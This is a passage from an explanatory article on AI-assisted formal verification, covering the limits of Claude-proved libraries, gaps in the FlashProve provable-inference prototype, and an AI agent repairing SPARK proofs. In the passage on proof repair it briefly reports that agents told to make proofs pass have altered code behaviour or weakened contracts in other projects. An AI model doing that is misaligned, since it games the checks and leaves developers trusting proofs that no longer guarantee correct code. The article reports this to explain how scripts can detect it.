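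The contract requires very little. A decompression library that rejected every file would meet it, because the library would never crash, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the result. This matters most for the programs that Claude repaired, because a repaired program that rejects some valid files also passes. Developers still need their ordinary tests to find out whether the repaired library works.

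The description of the environment narrows the guarantee further:

- **RISC-V.** Most phones and computers use other processors. Their machine code comes from a separate compilation, which the proof doesn't cover, so for most users the compiler is still in the trusted base.
- **One thread.** The proofs don't cover two parts of a program that run at the same time, so they can't rule out a race like the double refund.
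- **Static linking.** Each program contains all its library code in one file. Many real programs load shared libraries when they start, and an update can replace these after the proof.
- **Modelled Linux.** The proofs assume a particular description of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. If a real system call can return something that the description omits, the program may crash despite the proof.

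The 239 also include only targets that Claude proved. Anthropic is publishing specifications for the targets Claude could not prove, proofs for the targets that needed no code changes, and the previously unpublished parts of the trusted base. It has invited others to check them. Until they do, the overall result depends partly on the company's own account.

### A paper, a formal protocol and running code

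A project can also prove the right theorem about something other than the program people run. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, has this gap, as its developers acknowledge.

FlashProve addresses a problem with hosted AI models. A customer who pays for one model can't tell whether the reply came from it or from a cheaper substitute. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, the provider first commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it. The commitment works like a fingerprint of the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A program called the *prover* creates a cryptographic proof for each reply, and the customer checks it with another program, without seeing the weights. (Here "proof" means a file of about 19 MB that comes with a reply, and the verifier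 is a program that checks such files.)

The team used Lean to prove three properties of the protocol. An honest provider's proofs always pass (*completeness*), a false claim has almost no chance of passing (*soundness*), and the proofs reveal nothing about the weights (*zero knowledge*).

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the system exists in three versions: the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs. The team doesn't promise that they all agree. The evidence connecting them varies a lot:

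- Between the paper and the Lean protocol, a person has to compare the statements by hand. The team provides an interactive display to help.
- A slow verifier written in Lean has a proof that it accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers.
- The fast C++ verifier, meant for everyday use, has no such proof. It gave the same answer as the Lean verifier on every test.
- The prover has no formal checks at all.

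Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Claude helped to optimise the verification software. As with Cedar, the proof covers a simple reference version, while people use the fast one. The tests are useful evidence that the two verifiers agree, but an attacker would look for a forged proof that nobody had tested. In an important dispute, a customer could also run the Lean verifier, but would then be trusting Lean's compiler and run-time system, the layer where the lean-zip test found a fault.

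The lack of checks on the prover is less serious than it looks. If a correct verifier rejects false claims, people can trust a claim it accepts even when the prover is faulty. They can rely on a Lean proof written by an AI without trusting the AI for the same reason. But zero knowledge does depend on the prover, because a faulty one could put information about the weights into its output.

Even if the three versions agreed perfectly, they would leave some things out. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that the time it takes to create a proof might reveal something about the weights, a risk the team left out of this version. The zero-knowledge theorem is about the contents of the proof, so it can be true even if the weights leak through timing.

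FlashProve also covers a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always picks its next word the same way. Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers and some randomness. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the version the proof describes or accept a looser check.

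Developers can close some of these gaps by generating one version from another. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator, based on a precise definition of the source language, to an AI that reads the code and writes a formal model of it. When an AI modelled ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates a group of servers, its model stored received votes as a set and so kept outdated votes that the real code overwrites. A mechanical translator can also make mistakes, but fixing a faulty rule fixes every translation that used it. Where no such translator exists, Tolmach and Klaus suggest differential testing of the model against the program.

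### Keeping proofs working

Proofs also need maintenance, sometimes even when the code hasn't changed. A solver uses rules of thumb to decide what to try first, and a new version may use different ones. Most proofs get faster, but a few that used to take seconds may no longer finish in the time allowed.

In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for moving data safely in memory that he had proved correct seven years earlier. He wrote it in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language in which contracts and proof hints are part of the source. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer prove it. He knew he could fix this by running the proof, finding the checks that failed, allowing more time, and adding or adjusting hints where that wasn't enough. He estimated that this would take several days, and he had put it off for years.

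He gave an AI agent the job, along with the code, the tools and his original blog post. After a short discussion of strategy and a few hints from him, the agent repaired the proofs in about an hour, most of which was spent running the prover. He then asked it to make the proofs less demanding, and it reduced the time limit from 600 seconds to 120. This should make them less fragile, since a proof that needs nearly all its allotted time is likely to fail after the next small change.

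Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and this is one case that he chose to publish. The case was also favourable because the contracts and most of the reasoning were already in the file. He also knew that the code was right, so every failed check had to be a problem with the proof. The changes are public, so others can inspect them.

Repairing proofs is harder when the code has changed, because a failed proof may mean the change introduced a bug. An agent told to make the proofs pass might alter the code's behaviour or weaken a contract, as agents have done in other projects. When only the prover has changed, a script can catch this by stripping out the proof hints and checking that the remaining code and contracts are identical to the old ones. When the code was supposed to change, a script can still check that the contracts are the same, but the agent has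 to work out why each proof failed.

Proofs about machine code probably need more of this work. A new compiler version can produce different instructions from the same source, and the old proof doesn't apply to them. Each release of any of the 123 libraries will need at least a new check, and often a new proof. РБК-Украина reports that Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of old proofs to make this much cheaper. FlashProve's repository is an unmaintained research artifact, and nobody has taken on repairing its proofs.

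Changes in the trusted base also require attention. When developers fix a bug in a proof kernel, its users should recheck their old proofs, because one may have passed only because of the bug. Rechecking takes computing time but little human work.

To check the compiler and the run-time system, Ochem recommends running proved code with its contracts switched on, as groovy-verify's developers do.

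Assumptions about the outside world are harder to maintain because the proof still passes when they stop being true. If the bank's payment service starts sending some confirmations twice, someone has to notice the change.
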